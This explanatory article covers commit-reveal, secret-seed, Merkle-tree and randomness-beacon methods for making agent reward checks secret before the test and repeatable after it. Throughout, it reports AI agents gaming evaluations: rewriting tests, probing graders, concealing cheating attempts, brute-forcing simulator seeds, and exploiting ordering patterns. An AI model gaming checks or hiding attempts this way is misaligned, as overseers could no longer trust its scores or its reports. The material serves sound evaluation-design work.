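# Commit-reveal and secret-seed schemes for checking the rewards of learned agents

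## Why a reward check should be secret before the test and repeatable after it

A commit-reveal scheme lets one party keep a value secret and later prove which value it was. The party picks the value and publishes a commitment, which is a short string computed from the value. At an agreed time the party publishes the value, and anyone can check that it matches the commitment. Sealed-bid auctions and coin tosses between strangers online can work this way. The scheme is also useful for testing AI systems, because a test is most informative when the system has never seen it, but outsiders have good reason to trust the result only if they can run the same test again.

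An agent here is a learned system that acts in a simulator or on a real computer, and whose training or search raises a numerical score called the reward. A developer who wants a robot to walk might set the reward to the distance it covers in ten seconds. Distance is an imperfect proxy for walking, since a robot that throws itself forward and falls also covers some distance. Reward hacking means obtaining a high score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure. A reward check tests whether a high reward reflects the intended behaviour.

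Language-model agents can write and run code, which gives them many more ways to get an undeserved score. The US standards institute, NIST, collected examples in late 2025. Some models had rewritten the tests or the scoring code, others had looked up benchmark answers online, and agents repairing software had found information about later versions of the project in its version history. An unintended solution spoils the measurement whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule, a question NIST leaves aside.

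### How often leading models hack their rewards

Recent reward-hacking rates differ widely between models. Gray Swan (2026), which tests AI systems for safety and security, announced a reward-hacking benchmark on 1 December. In its results, the five models with the lowest rates, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, ranged from 0.7% to 9.5%. Press reports list slightly different models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives 0.8% across 25 scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 4.1% each for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One failure in 25 would be 4%, so the 0.8% rate presumably comes from many runs of the same few scenarios.

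*CheatBench*, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), produced higher figures for the same models. Its assignments call for honest work but leave a way to cheat within reach, such as a photograph whose metadata point to a file containing the answer. Averaged over ten categories of task, the cheating rate was 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, about 75% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 77.9% for Grok 4.7. The results were very sensitive to small changes in wording. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompts lowered GPT-6 Astra's average from 47.4% to 2.8%. A cheating rate therefore means little without the exact test that produced it, which is one reason to want tests that other people can repeat.

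### Seeds, generators and hash functions

A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long stream of numbers that look random. A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. It gives 6, 1, 8, 11 from the seed 7 and 13, 4, 7, 6 from the seed 2. Anyone who starts from 7 will get the same stream every time.

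Test designers use such streams to build test cases. The first number might set the slope of a floor, and the second its slipperiness. In the benchmark behind *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), the task's identifier and a seed completely determine every page of data. Anyone with the generator's code and the seed can therefore recreate the entire test, however large.

The toy rule would make a very bad secret test. It has sixteen possible states, and anyone who sees one output can compute all the later ones. Cryptographers design generators for which seeing part of the stream gives no practical help in predicting the rest, provided the seed is too long to guess.

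A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 hexadecimal digits. Its hash of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, and adding a full stop to the sentence changes those digits to ef537f25. Someone who publishes the hash of a file cannot later pass off a different file as the original, because any reader can compute the new file's hash and compare it with the published one.

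### Why neither a public seed nor a fresh draw is enough

If a tester publishes one seed and uses it for every test, anyone can repeat the test, but the agent can also fit it. Fitting requires no intention to deceive, because training favours whatever behaviour raises the score on the repeated cases. This happened to a simulated walker in ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026), a collection of day-long tasks for agents. Agents that can run code can exploit a known seed more directly, by running the generator themselves. One CheatBench task asks for the number of pieces in a jigsaw puzzle, and Phan and colleagues count reproducing the seeded generator as cheating.

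*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a predictable generator as one of several "exposures", or shortcuts to the score that a test leaves open. Shao, Chen and colleagues audited 2,385 records of agent runs from 15 benchmarks. In one of these, AutoLab, they found evidence of exposures and reward hacking in two thirds of the tasks. They also insist that an open shortcut does not invalidate a run in which the agent never used it.

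Suppose the tester instead draws fresh random numbers for every test and keeps no record of them. The agent has no fixed test to fit, but nobody can repeat the test. If the robot falls twelve times, its developer cannot find out what ground it fell on. A competitor cannot confirm that the ground was as rough as the tester claimed if the robot never falls. A tester who disliked the first result could also draw new numbers and report the second result.

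Fresh draws can also reward luck. In an EdgeBench task built on the dungeon game NetHack, an agent removed a fixed seed after recognising that more variation raised its chance of a high score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its mean was 484.

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe the same conflict for written test questions. Published questions may end up in training data, but outsiders cannot judge the quality of hidden ones. The conflict can be resolved because a check needs to be secret while the agent can still change, but doesn't need to be repeatable until there is a result to repeat.

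### Four parties and what each might do wrong

The first party, the agent, may attack the test instead of doing the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for this in its own hacking exercises, which limit what a model may touch. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis tried to cheat, and that some probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the solution. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts in 7.8% to 14.1% of each model's 475 runs. The models did not reliably admit the attempts when asked, so a reward check cannot rely on the agent's own account.

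The developer who trains an agent usually gains from a good test result. A developer who learns the test cases can train on them. A developer can also submit one version for testing and release another, or run the test repeatedly and report the best attempt. *FLMNet* (2026), a paper about predicting clicks on advertisements, describes a tool that guards against swapping one version for another. Before using any test data, the tool measures each saved model again on older data and rejects the model unless the result matches the recorded one to within two millionths. The tool also blocks a second run in the same output folder, but it cannot detect a run directed to another folder, so preventing repeated tests depends on people following the procedure.

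The validator prepares and runs the check, and may favour or harm the developer. A validator can pick a seed that produces easy ground, pass the seed to a friend, or replace it after seeing the scores. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) raises a related worry that, when several organisations test one another's models, an operator can claim to have judged the answers blind and the others cannot verify it.

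An auditor is anyone who later verifies that the validator ran the check as promised. Auditors can carelessly approve a result without rerunning anything, or they can collude with the party under audit. Karamuk and colleagues object to schemes in which a single outside auditor draws the sample, because everyone else must then trust that auditor. If the evidence is public, a second auditor can check the first.

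A company that tests its own agent holds two of these roles, developer and validator. Outsiders then have the most reason to ask for proof that the test stayed the same.

### Hiding the test from the agent and proving that it did not change

Isolating the test keeps it away from the agent. EdgeBench uses two containers, which are sealed-off software environments. The agent works in one that holds no hidden material. When it submits its work, the system copies the work into the other, runs the hidden tests there, returns only the feedback that the task allows, and destroys that container. Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, argues that the barrier has to be built into the system, because an agent can disobey a written instruction not to look at the grader.

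Isolating the test from the agent does not protect outsiders from the validator, who has full access to the test. Trashchenkov's benchmark, which covers 41 kinds of problem in electric power engineering, lets anyone read the generator that produces the hidden cases, but the operator keeps the seed private. Outsiders can therefore judge what sort of cases the agent faced, but they cannot tell whether the operator chose one seed beforehand and kept to it.

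A commitment supplies that evidence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that repeating a test requires stable inputs, and that a cryptographic commitment can help verify that confidential bank data has not changed. But a commitment does not stop an agent from reading a seed that the validator has left on a shared disk, so a sound reward check needs both a commitment and secrecy before the test.

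### A walking robot and 100 hidden episodes

For example, a developer might train a controller, the program that moves a simulated two-legged robot's legs, to walk as far as possible, and get a high reward. The reward check tests whether the robot can walk on ground it has not walked on before. In each of 100 short walks, called episodes, numbers from the generator set the slope, the grip of the floor and the timing of a sideways push. The validator counts the episodes in which the robot falls.

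Varying the conditions is part of the test. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), a particle physics benchmark, does this with "sealed worlds", simulated datasets whose true values the evaluator chooses and hides. Each world has a different true value, so only a method that works across all of them recovers every right answer.

The check takes a week.

1. Monday, commit. The validator draws a long random seed, hashes it together with some extra random data (the salt, which prevents guessing) and publishes the hash. The validator also publishes the generator's code, the simulator version and the number of falls that counts as failure.
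2. Tuesday, freeze. The developer stops training, hands over the controller and publishes the hash of its file.
3. Wednesday, test. On a machine where the controller cannot reach the seed, the validator expands the seed into 100 episodes, runs them, and publishes the number of falls.
4. Thursday, reveal. The validator publishes the seed and the salt.
5. Friday, replay. An auditor hashes the seed and salt and compares the result with Monday's string, checks the controller's file against Tuesday's hash, generates the 100 episodes again, reruns them and compares the falls.

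This order protects the developer and the validator from each other. The validator fixed the seed before receiving the final controller, so it could not choose a seed to favor or hurt that controller. The developer saw the seed only after training was over. A dishonest validator could still leak the seed to the developer on Monday night, but using randomness that nobody can know until after the freeze would prevent this. Once the seed is revealed, the next version of the controller needs a new one, because its developer can now train on all 100 episodes.

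How much can 100 episodes detect? Suppose the robot falls in 5% of all the episodes that the generator could produce. It stays upright in any one of them with probability 0.95. If the episodes are independent, the probability that it stays upright in all 100 is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6%. The check would almost certainly record at least one fall, and on average it would record five. A check that used a single episode would miss the problem 95% of the time, and repeating that same episode 100 times would not help.

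Rarer faults are harder to catch. A robot that falls in 1% of episodes has about a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without a fall (0.99^100 ≈ 0.366), and the validator would need 299 episodes to bring that chance below 5%. So 100 episodes without a fall are good evidence against a fall rate much above 3%, but weak evidence against lower rates.

These figures assume that the developer trained the controller without knowing the seed. If the developer had trained it on the 100 test episodes, the robot could pass all of them and still fall in 5% of the others, and the probability of missing the fault would be close to 100%.

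## Committing to a secret seed

Cryptographers divide a commitment scheme into three steps: commit, open and verify. In the robot check, the validator published the hash on Monday (commit), the seed and salt were released on Thursday (open), and the auditor made the comparison on Friday (verify). *PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026), a protocol that lets a buyer value a dataset before paying for it, also includes a setup step that produces public parameters. For a hash-based commitment, setup amounts to agreeing on a hash function and on how to write down its inputs.

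### Hiding and binding

A commitment is hiding if the published string reveals nothing about the secret, so the agent and its developer cannot use it to prepare for the test. It is binding if the validator cannot open it to a different secret, which protects everyone else from a validator who would change the seed after committing to it.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Fingerprinting Generative Adversarial Networks*, state both properties formally. Let Com(x, h) be the commitment to a secret x with n random bits h. The scheme is binding if, for every algorithm A that runs in a practical amount of time,

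Pr[A finds a pair (x′, h′) ≠ (x, h) with Com(x′, h′) = Com(x, h)] ≤ ε(n),

where ε(n) is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n. The scheme is hiding if no such algorithm can tell a commitment to x from a commitment to x′, whatever the two secrets are. This is a demanding definition. The attacker may already know both candidates, and only has to work out which of them the validator chose.

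At least one of the two properties can hold only if the attacker's computing power is limited. If each string fits only one secret, an attacker with unlimited computing power could find it by trying every possible secret. If a string fits several secrets, the same attacker could find a second way to open it.

Li and colleagues use commitments to help the owner of an image-generating model prove that somebody has copied it. The owner prepares n test images and n unusual labels, commits to each of these 2n items with its own random string, and opens the commitments in a dispute. The labels come from a limited list, so without the random strings anyone could hash every label and see which one matched.

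### Why the salt matters

A simple practical scheme hashes the secret x together with a salt r of 256 random bits:

c = SHA-256(r ‖ x).

The sign ‖ means writing one string after the other.

The scheme is binding because a validator who could open c in two ways would have found two inputs with the same hash. NIST's *Hash Functions* rates SHA-256's collision resistance at 128 bits, meaning that finding such a pair takes about 2^128 hash computations. The exponent is half the length of the hash because any two computed hashes may match, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of hashes. The blog post *SHAllengers* reports that a desktop computer running the password-cracking program hashcat computed about 9.3 billion SHA-256 hashes a second. A billion such computers would need about a trillion years to compute 2^128 hashes.

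The salt keeps the seed hidden. Suppose the validator leaves it out and publishes the plain SHA-256 hash of the seed 42, which begins 73475cb4. Anyone can hash 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the forty-third attempt will produce the same hash. This attack doesn't require a flaw in SHA-256, because NIST's figure of 256 bits for the difficulty of working back from a hash to an input applies to a randomly chosen hash value, not to the hash of a small number. At the speed above, the desktop computer could try all 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers in under half a second. With the salt, it would also have to guess 256 random bits.

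The salt in a commitment has to stay secret until the reveal. Password databases also use salts, but they usually store each salt next to its hash, so someone who steals the database can read both.

A secret that is hard to guess needs no salt. The Ramanujan Machine, a research project that uses computers to find mathematical conjectures, ran a challenge in 2026 whose website lists submissions by name, SHA-256 hash and time to the second. The organisers promised credit in order of submission. Nobody can guess a proof several pages long from its hash, but someone could guess a one-word answer, just as they could guess the number 42.

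A commitment is secure only if its hash function is, and hash functions can be broken. NIST deprecated an older one, SHA-1, in 2011. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards were not affected. One of those standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, consists almost entirely of hash computations, so SHA-256 is presumably unaffected.

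In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026) is confident in the security of symmetric cryptography, the family of methods that includes hash functions. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had just improved an attack on the cipher AES, but only on a version with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the full 10. The model found no stronger attack.

### One master seed for 100 episodes

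The robot check needs 100 seeds, one for each episode, but the validator can commit to all of them at once. On Monday the validator draws a master seed s of 256 random bits, computes g, the hash of the test generator's code, and publishes

c = SHA-256("robot-check" ‖ s ‖ g).

A random seed of this length also serves as a salt, since nobody has a list of likely values to try. The formula therefore leaves out a separate salt.

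Including g in the hash commits the validator to the generator's code as well as the seed. Otherwise the validator could keep the promised seed and still make the test easier, for instance by halving the steepest slope in the generator. The hash lets an auditor detect such a change without having saved a copy of Monday's code.

The label "robot-check" keeps this hash from coinciding with a hash that the validator computes for another purpose. Cryptographers call this domain separation, and NIST's customisable hash function, cSHAKE, has a built-in place for such labels. The parts of the input also need fixed lengths or clear separators. Without them, "robot-1" followed by "23" would be the same input as "robot-12" followed by "3".

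The validator has to publish c somewhere it cannot edit later. Wong and colleagues post commitments on a blockchain, a shared ledger that participants can add to but not change. A dated archive run by another organisation could also work.

To get the seed for episode i of epoch e, the validator computes

k(e, i) = HMAC(s, e ‖ i).

An epoch is one round of the check, so Wednesday's test is epoch 1. HMAC is a standard way of mixing a secret key into a hash, using two nested hash computations. Nobody can predict one output from the others without the key s, so a leaked seed for episode 12 would reveal nothing about episode 13. If the seeds instead counted upwards from s, one leaked seed would reveal all the others. An auditor can also rebuild episode 57 without generating the previous 56, because the episodes don't depend on their order.

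On Thursday the validator publishes s. The auditor can then do the following.

1. Hash the generator's code to obtain g.
2. Hash the label, s and g, and compare the result with c.
3. Compute HMAC(s, 1 ‖ 1) to HMAC(s, 1 ‖ 100).
4. Run the generator on these 100 seeds to obtain each episode's slope, grip and push.
5. Compare these conditions with the validator's records of the test.

This check should take seconds, because no robot has to walk. If everything matches, the recorded conditions are the ones that Monday's seed and code produce. The auditor still has to rerun the walks to check the number of falls.

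*CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar derivation that is repeatable but not secret. In this benchmark, language models plan trips with tools that each have a price, and must find the cheapest sequence of tools. To price a basic tool, the program hashes a global seed, the query's identifier and the tool's name with SHA-256, then uses the result to seed a random draw between 15 and 25. Each query therefore gets its own prices. But the published settings give the global seed as 42, so a developer could compute every price in advance, including the new prices that take effect partway through some tasks to test whether the agent can change its plan.

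Qian and colleagues say there is no risk of memorisation because the agent cannot see these changes in advance and starts each task with no memory of the others. That is a good argument if the agent has no access to the code and was not trained on the resulting prices, but it doesn't cover a developer who trains on them. Their three runs with different global seeds gave consistent results, which is some evidence that the scores did not depend on one particular seed.

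CostBench seeds the disruptions within a task by adding 100 to a base seed each time. This makes no difference while the seed is public, but in a secret check, an agent that worked out one of these seeds could calculate the others.

### Searching for a short seed

The master seed is too long to guess, but the simulator may not use its full length. Many simulators accept only 32-bit seeds, which allow 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible values. The older random-number functions in the Python library NumPy have this limit when seeded with a single integer. With such a simulator, the validator has to cut each 256-bit HMAC output down to 32 bits, and an agent can search for those 32 bits without attacking the commitment.

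The agent runs the public generator on every candidate seed and keeps those that reproduce its first observation, such as the slope of the floor and the starting position of the robot's joints. If the robot measures the slope to one part in 1,000, one reading cuts 4.3 billion candidates to about 4.3 million. Four independent readings of that precision will nearly always leave only the true seed. The agent then knows when the sideways push will come and can brace for it.

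If the generator takes ten microseconds per seed, the whole search takes about 12 hours on one processor core, or 43 seconds on 1,000 cores. The developer could also run the search before the test and store the results in a table, which would take up about 52 gigabytes at 12 bytes per seed. A small neural network that only moves the robot's legs could not run this search itself, but a language-model agent that can run code might.

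Shao and colleagues describe a search of this kind on a bandit problem from MLS-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and must balance trying new options against repeating good ones. The seed was visible as a command-line setting. One agent wrote 42 into its solution. Another tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the numbers from the first round to within 10^−12. It then used that seed to reconstruct the hidden payoffs and chose the best option in every round. The score rose from about 0.4, which a genuine strategy would get, to a perfect 1.0.

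Shao and colleagues constructed this run as a probe to test whether their auditing method could explain a shortcut hidden in normal-looking code. In a separate audit of 139 runs on MLS-Bench Lite, they found no shortcut that had inflated a score. The probe is therefore evidence that the attack works, but not that agents often attempt it.

The search was also small, covering less than 0.005% of the 32-bit range, and presumably succeeded because the seed was a low number. A random 32-bit seed would probably have defeated this search, but a search of the whole range would still have found it. A scan for forbidden file access would have missed the attack, because the code never touched a private file. The code revealed the attack by setting up a random-number generator 200,000 times.

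Shao and colleagues recommend drawing seeds from a cryptographic source that the agent cannot enumerate. For the robot, the validator could compute the slope, grip and push from the full HMAC outputs and pass them to the simulator as settings, instead of using the simulator's seed. If the simulator needs a 32-bit seed, the validator can derive a separate one for each source of randomness, such as HMAC(s, e ‖ i ‖ "push") for the push. An agent that recovers the slope's seed then learns nothing about the push. CostBench already gives each tool its own seed in this way.

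Separate seeds also help when testing speed. In another constructed probe, the test ran a program three times to warm up and then timed it on the same inputs. The agent's program stored its answers during the warm-up and looked them up during the timed run, which took about 0.009 milliseconds. Using different seeds for the warm-up and the timed run would remove this shortcut.

### Patterns that every seed shares

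Keeping the seed secret does not help if all the generator's test cases share a pattern that an agent can exploit. Shao and colleagues constructed an example from causal discovery, the task of working out from data which variables influence which. The answer is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The arrows' directions are hard to find because two variables that rise and fall together can look much the same whichever one is the cause.

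The generator in this probe always listed causes before their effects. An agent raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639 by allowing arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and the order of the list determines which way an arrow can point in each pair.

The shortcut would have worked just as well with a secret 256-bit seed and a valid commitment, because a new seed would have changed the data but not the ordering rule. Shuffling the variables before showing them to the agent fixes this. The validator can derive a seed for the shuffle too, which keeps it repeatable.

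The robot check would have the same weakness if the push always came in the fifth second. A controller could learn to brace at that moment and pass under every seed, yet fall when pushed at any other time. Publishing the generator's code lets outsiders look for such patterns before the test, but the developer can look for them too.

Predictable generators seem to be a rare cause of misleading scores. Shao and colleagues traced 7 of 352 misleading runs to them, compared with 303 in which the answer was available from another source. But they rank this kind of shortcut as the hardest to detect, based on judgement rather than measurement. The causal-discovery probe makes the ranking plausible. Assumptions about the order of variables are legitimate in causal discovery, so the agent's code looked like a reasonable method.

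### Opening some seeds with a Merkle tree

Publishing s reveals every episode of every epoch that uses it. A validator who wants to reveal a few episodes and keep the rest secret for later needs a commitment that can be opened in parts. A Merkle tree provides such a commitment by combining many hashes into one.

1. The validator hashes each episode's number and seed together with a separate salt. This gives eight hashes, L1 to L8, called leaves.
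2. The validator hashes the leaves in pairs (L1 with L2, L3 with L4, and so on), then hashes the four results in pairs, and finally hashes the last two together. The final hash is the root.
3. The validator publishes only the root.
4. To open episode 3, the validator publishes its seed and salt, and three other hashes: L4, the hash of L1 and L2, and the hash that covers episodes 5 to 8.
5. The auditor computes L3 from the seed and salt, combines it with the three hashes in order, and compares the result with the root.

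Doubling the number of episodes adds only one hash to each opening. A tree for 100 episodes, padded to 128 leaves, needs seven hashes per opening, or 224 bytes. Wong and colleagues call the tree's guarantee position binding, which means nobody can open the same position to two different values without finding a collision in the hash function.

The salts are essential because opening episode 3 also publishes L4, whose seed should stay secret. Without a salt, L4 would be the hash of only an episode number and a 32-bit seed, and a desktop computer could recover the seed in about half a second.

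The auditor, not the validator, should choose which episodes to open, and only after the validator has published a result for every episode. In PrivaDE, the seller commits to every record and the buyer challenges records at random. If a validator has falsified 5 of the 100 robot episodes, an auditor who opens 20 at random has a 68% chance of opening at least one of the five. The validator can reuse the 80 unopened episodes for the next version of the controller, though every score on them gives the developer some information.

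### Opening one seed per epoch with a hash chain

If the validator repeats the check every week, a hash chain lets one published value cover the whole year. Each week has its own master seed, which is the hash of the following week's seed.

1. The validator draws a random 256-bit value z52 for the last week.
2. The validator computes z51 = SHA-256(z52), then z50 = SHA-256(z51), and continues down to z0.
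3. The validator publishes z0.
4. In week 1 the validator uses z1 as the master seed and publishes it after the test. The auditor checks that SHA-256(z1) equals z0.
5. In week 2 the validator uses z2, and the auditor checks that SHA-256(z2) equals z1. The same check works for every later week.

Computing z1 from z2 takes one hash computation, but recovering z2 from z1 requires finding an input that produces a given hash, which NIST rates at 256 bits of difficulty for SHA-256. Each seed the validator reveals therefore also serves as the commitment to the next one.

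The validator must not derive episode seeds by the same rule as the chain. If it used SHA-256(z2) as an episode seed in week 2, that seed would be z1, which has been public since week 1. It can use HMAC(z2, 2 ‖ i) instead.

A chain also makes it harder to omit a week's result unnoticed. Suppose the validator runs the test in week 3, dislikes the result and never publishes z3. When it publishes z4 a week later, anyone can hash z4 to obtain z3 and ask for the missing result.

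The disadvantage is that the validator has to guard a year's worth of secrets. Someone who steals z10 can compute all the earlier seeds but none of the later ones, while someone who steals z52 can compute every seed for the year. The validator can limit the damage by using shorter chains.

### The validator's choice of seed

A commitment prevents the validator from changing the seed later, but the validator can still choose a favorable seed before committing. The validator could try many seeds on an earlier version of the controller and commit to the one with the fewest falls. Every hash would still match, but the published number of falls would probably be too low. To prevent this, the seed would have to depend on randomness that is generated only after the controller is frozen and that the validator does not control.

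## Randomness that appears only after the agent is fixed

Grinding means trying many seeds or commitments and keeping the one with the most favourable result. It would work well against the robot check. Suppose the robot falls in 3% of episodes, and passes only if it completes all 100 without a fall. It then passes on about 5% of master seeds (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). A validator who wants to help the developer can draw 60 master seeds, try the controller on each in private, and commit to one that produces a pass. The probability of finding at least one is

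1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95.

The search takes at most 6,000 simulated walks. Each lasts ten seconds, so one processor would need less than 17 hours even if the simulator ran in real time. An audit would find nothing wrong, because the robot really doesn't fall in any of the 100 episodes. The result is still nearly worthless, because a robot this bad had a 95% chance of getting it.

A hostile validator can also grind for a seed that makes a controller look bad. If the controller passes on 95% of seeds, 60 tries would probably turn up one on which it fails.

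One defence is to compute the seed from a fixed rule, so that nobody chooses it. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, did this when they trained a language model with the help of computers that anyone could contribute. The contributed machines ran the model's attempts at maths and programming problems. Contributors free to choose could have picked easy problems, or ones they had already completed. Each machine therefore had to draw its problems from

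seed = node address × step + number of submissions for this step,

where the node address identifies the machine. The trainers repeated the draw to check that the machine had used the right problems.

Under this rule, anyone can compute the seeds for later steps, and a contributor could presumably create 60 addresses and register the one with the most favorable seeds. This does little harm for training problems, which don't have to be secret, but in a reward check it would let the developer train the agent on the test.

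### Freezing the agent before drawing the test

A better defence is to draw the numbers that determine the test only after the developer has published the hash of the controller's file. The developer then can't train on the test, and if the draw is outside the validator's control, the validator can't try many values and keep the one that gives the result it wants.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in schemes that certify a private model. In these schemes, the provider commits to the model, then uses a zero-knowledge proof (a way of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it) to show that the model is accurate on the auditor's data. The weakness appears when the provider sees those data before committing.

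In one attack, the provider trains on the audit examples with the correct labels, but adds slightly altered, mislabeled copies of each. It also reverses the labels on the rest of its training data. A decision tree trained this way gives the right answer on the audit examples and the wrong answer almost everywhere else. One such model could pass an audit with over 99% accuracy, yet score below 30% on fresh data from the same source. Everything in the proof is true, since the committed model really is that accurate on the audit data.

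The attack still worked when the provider knew only a small fraction of the audit data. Adding copies of the audit examples to the training set also let the attack pass Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two samples' averages. Of nine published schemes that Luck and colleagues reviewed, three were open to such forgery, and another three would be if the auditor used public data. Most experiments used decision trees, and the results for neural networks are preliminary.

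Their remedy is to commit, then sample, then prove. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t. After the provider commits, the auditor draws n fresh examples and accepts the model if its measured error is at most t + δ, where δ is a margin for bad luck. A model whose true error exceeds t + 2δ then passes with probability at most

2e^(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.02, this is about 0.0007. With only 100 robot episodes, the same confidence requires δ = 0.2, which is far too coarse to be useful. The earlier calculation for 100 episodes without a fall gives a much tighter bound because it applies only to a perfect score.

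Drawing the audit's randomness after the model is fixed does not make certificates about how a provider trained the model reliable. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much a model can reveal about any one record in its training data. A provider can weaken that protection by including several copies of a person's record, even if it knows nothing about the audit.

### Flipping a coin by telephone

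Whichever party draws the seed after the freeze, validator or developer, can grind on the final controller. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) solves this problem for two people who distrust each other. Alice and Bob have divorced, live in different cities, and want to toss a coin for the car. Alice picks a number and sends Bob a commitment to it. Bob guesses whether the number is odd or even, and Alice then reveals it. The commitment hides the number from Bob until he has guessed and prevents Alice from changing it afterwards.

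Blum based the commitment on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Bob multiplies two secret primes to get n, and Alice picks a number x and sends the remainder of x² after division by n. If n were 21 and Alice picked 5, she would send 4, but 2, 16 and 19 would also give 4. The Jacobi symbol, which is easy to compute, equals +1 for 5 and 16 and −1 for 2 and 19, so Bob guesses the symbol instead of odd or even. He can't compute the answer from 4, because 4 is equally consistent with both symbols. To cheat, Alice would need a number with the opposite symbol that also gives 4, such as 2. But then she could factor n, because 5 − 2 = 3 is one of its primes. With the 80-digit primes that Blum proposed, factoring n was infeasible in 1981.

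Alice ends up with random bits that she could not choose and Bob does not know, and she can prove later what they were. A validator needs this kind of seed. However, outsiders have no reason to trust the coin toss if Alice and Bob secretly work together, as a validator and a developer might. Public randomness can replace Bob's guess.

### Dice and randomness beacons

Election officials in several US states use dice to generate public randomness for risk-limiting audits, which compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count. Georgia Recorder (2026) describes a May 2026 audit in which twenty people each rolled a ten-sided die to make a 20-digit number. That number determined which ballots election workers in Georgia's 159 counties would check.

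Colorado draws the seed for its election audits after votes can no longer be changed, just as the seed for checking an agent is drawn after the agent is frozen. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2025) cites a rule that sets the meeting for the thirteenth day after the election. For the 2024 primary, the Colorado Secretary of State (2024) chose the contests to audit on 28 June and published the seed, 99401545052960625702, afterwards. According to the Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed*, observers there can reproduce the whole sample from the seed, a public program and the ballot manifest, which lists the stored ballots.

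Dice are easy to understand and hard to rig in front of an audience. But anyone who was not there has to trust the witnesses, and checking rewards weekly would require a weekly meeting.

A randomness beacon is a public service that issues signed random values on a schedule. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (Mell, Kelsey and Shook, 2017) gives three requirements for a beacon: nobody outside it can predict a value, it never releases a value before the value's timestamp, and it issues only one value for each time.

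NIST runs a prototype that publishes 512 random bits every minute. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, the cryptographer Ron Rivest helped motivate the project by suggesting that public randomness could be useful for auditing voting machines. Each value includes a number, a time, a signature and the hash of the previous value, so even NIST cannot secretly change an old one. NIST warns against using the values as secret keys, since anyone can read them.

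A beacon with one operator requires trust in that operator. Mell and colleagues, who all worked at NIST, acknowledge that the operator of the NIST beacon could predict and influence future values. The published number is the output of a hash function, so the operator cannot set it directly, but could presumably generate many candidates and publish a convenient one. Blockchain hashes have a similar weakness, because a miner who dislikes the hash of a new block can discard the block.

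### How drand divides the trust

The drand beacon has no single operator. It belongs to the League of Entropy, which Cloudflare's *League of Entropy* describes as a consortium of organisations. Each operator holds a share of a signing key, and nobody holds the whole key. In each round, at least a fixed number of operators jointly sign a message, and the hash of their signature is the random value. One drand network does this every 30 seconds and a newer one every three seconds.

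The shares are points on a curve. With a threshold of two, the curve is a straight line p(z) = x + az, where x is the signing key and a is random. If x = 5 and a = 4, the first three operators hold

p(1) = 9, p(2) = 13, p(3) = 17.

Any two points determine the line's value at zero, but a single point gives no information about it. Operators 1 and 2 could compute 2 × 9 − 13 = 5, and operators 2 and 3 could compute 3 × 13 − 2 × 17 = 5. The real scheme uses remainders after division by a very large prime, and a higher threshold requires a curve of higher degree.

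The operators never have to reveal their shares to each other. *Beyond Leaderless* describes the signing step for a beacon of this type: *Beyond Leaderless* (2026) has operator i raise a hash of the round number, H(T), to the power of its share. This produces a partial signature σᵢ = H(T)^p(i). Anyone can then combine two of them:

σ₁² / σ₂ = H(T)^(2p(1) − p(2)) = H(T)^x.

Operators 2 and 3 would get the same H(T)^x from σ₂³ / σ₃². Nobody computes x along the way, and anyone can check the finished signature against the group's public key. Nobody needs to know x at the start either. As drand's *Cryptography* explains, each operator contributes its own secret, divides it among the others, and adds up the pieces it receives.

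The value is unpredictable because a group smaller than the threshold cannot produce the signature. It is unique because each message has only one valid signature, whichever operators take part. Many common signature schemes would be unsuitable. ECDSA, for instance, uses a fresh random number for each signature, so signers could produce many valid signatures on the same message and keep the one whose hash they preferred.

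The threshold has to be high enough to prevent collusion and low enough to tolerate failures. *DFINITY Technology Overview Series, Consensus System* (2018) gives the conditions for another beacon of this kind. If t of n operators must sign, dishonest operators cannot predict the value if there are at most t − 1 of them, and cannot block it if there are at most n − t. With 21 operators and a threshold of 11, ten dishonest operators could neither predict nor block the value, but eleven could compute every future value in private, and outsiders might never notice.

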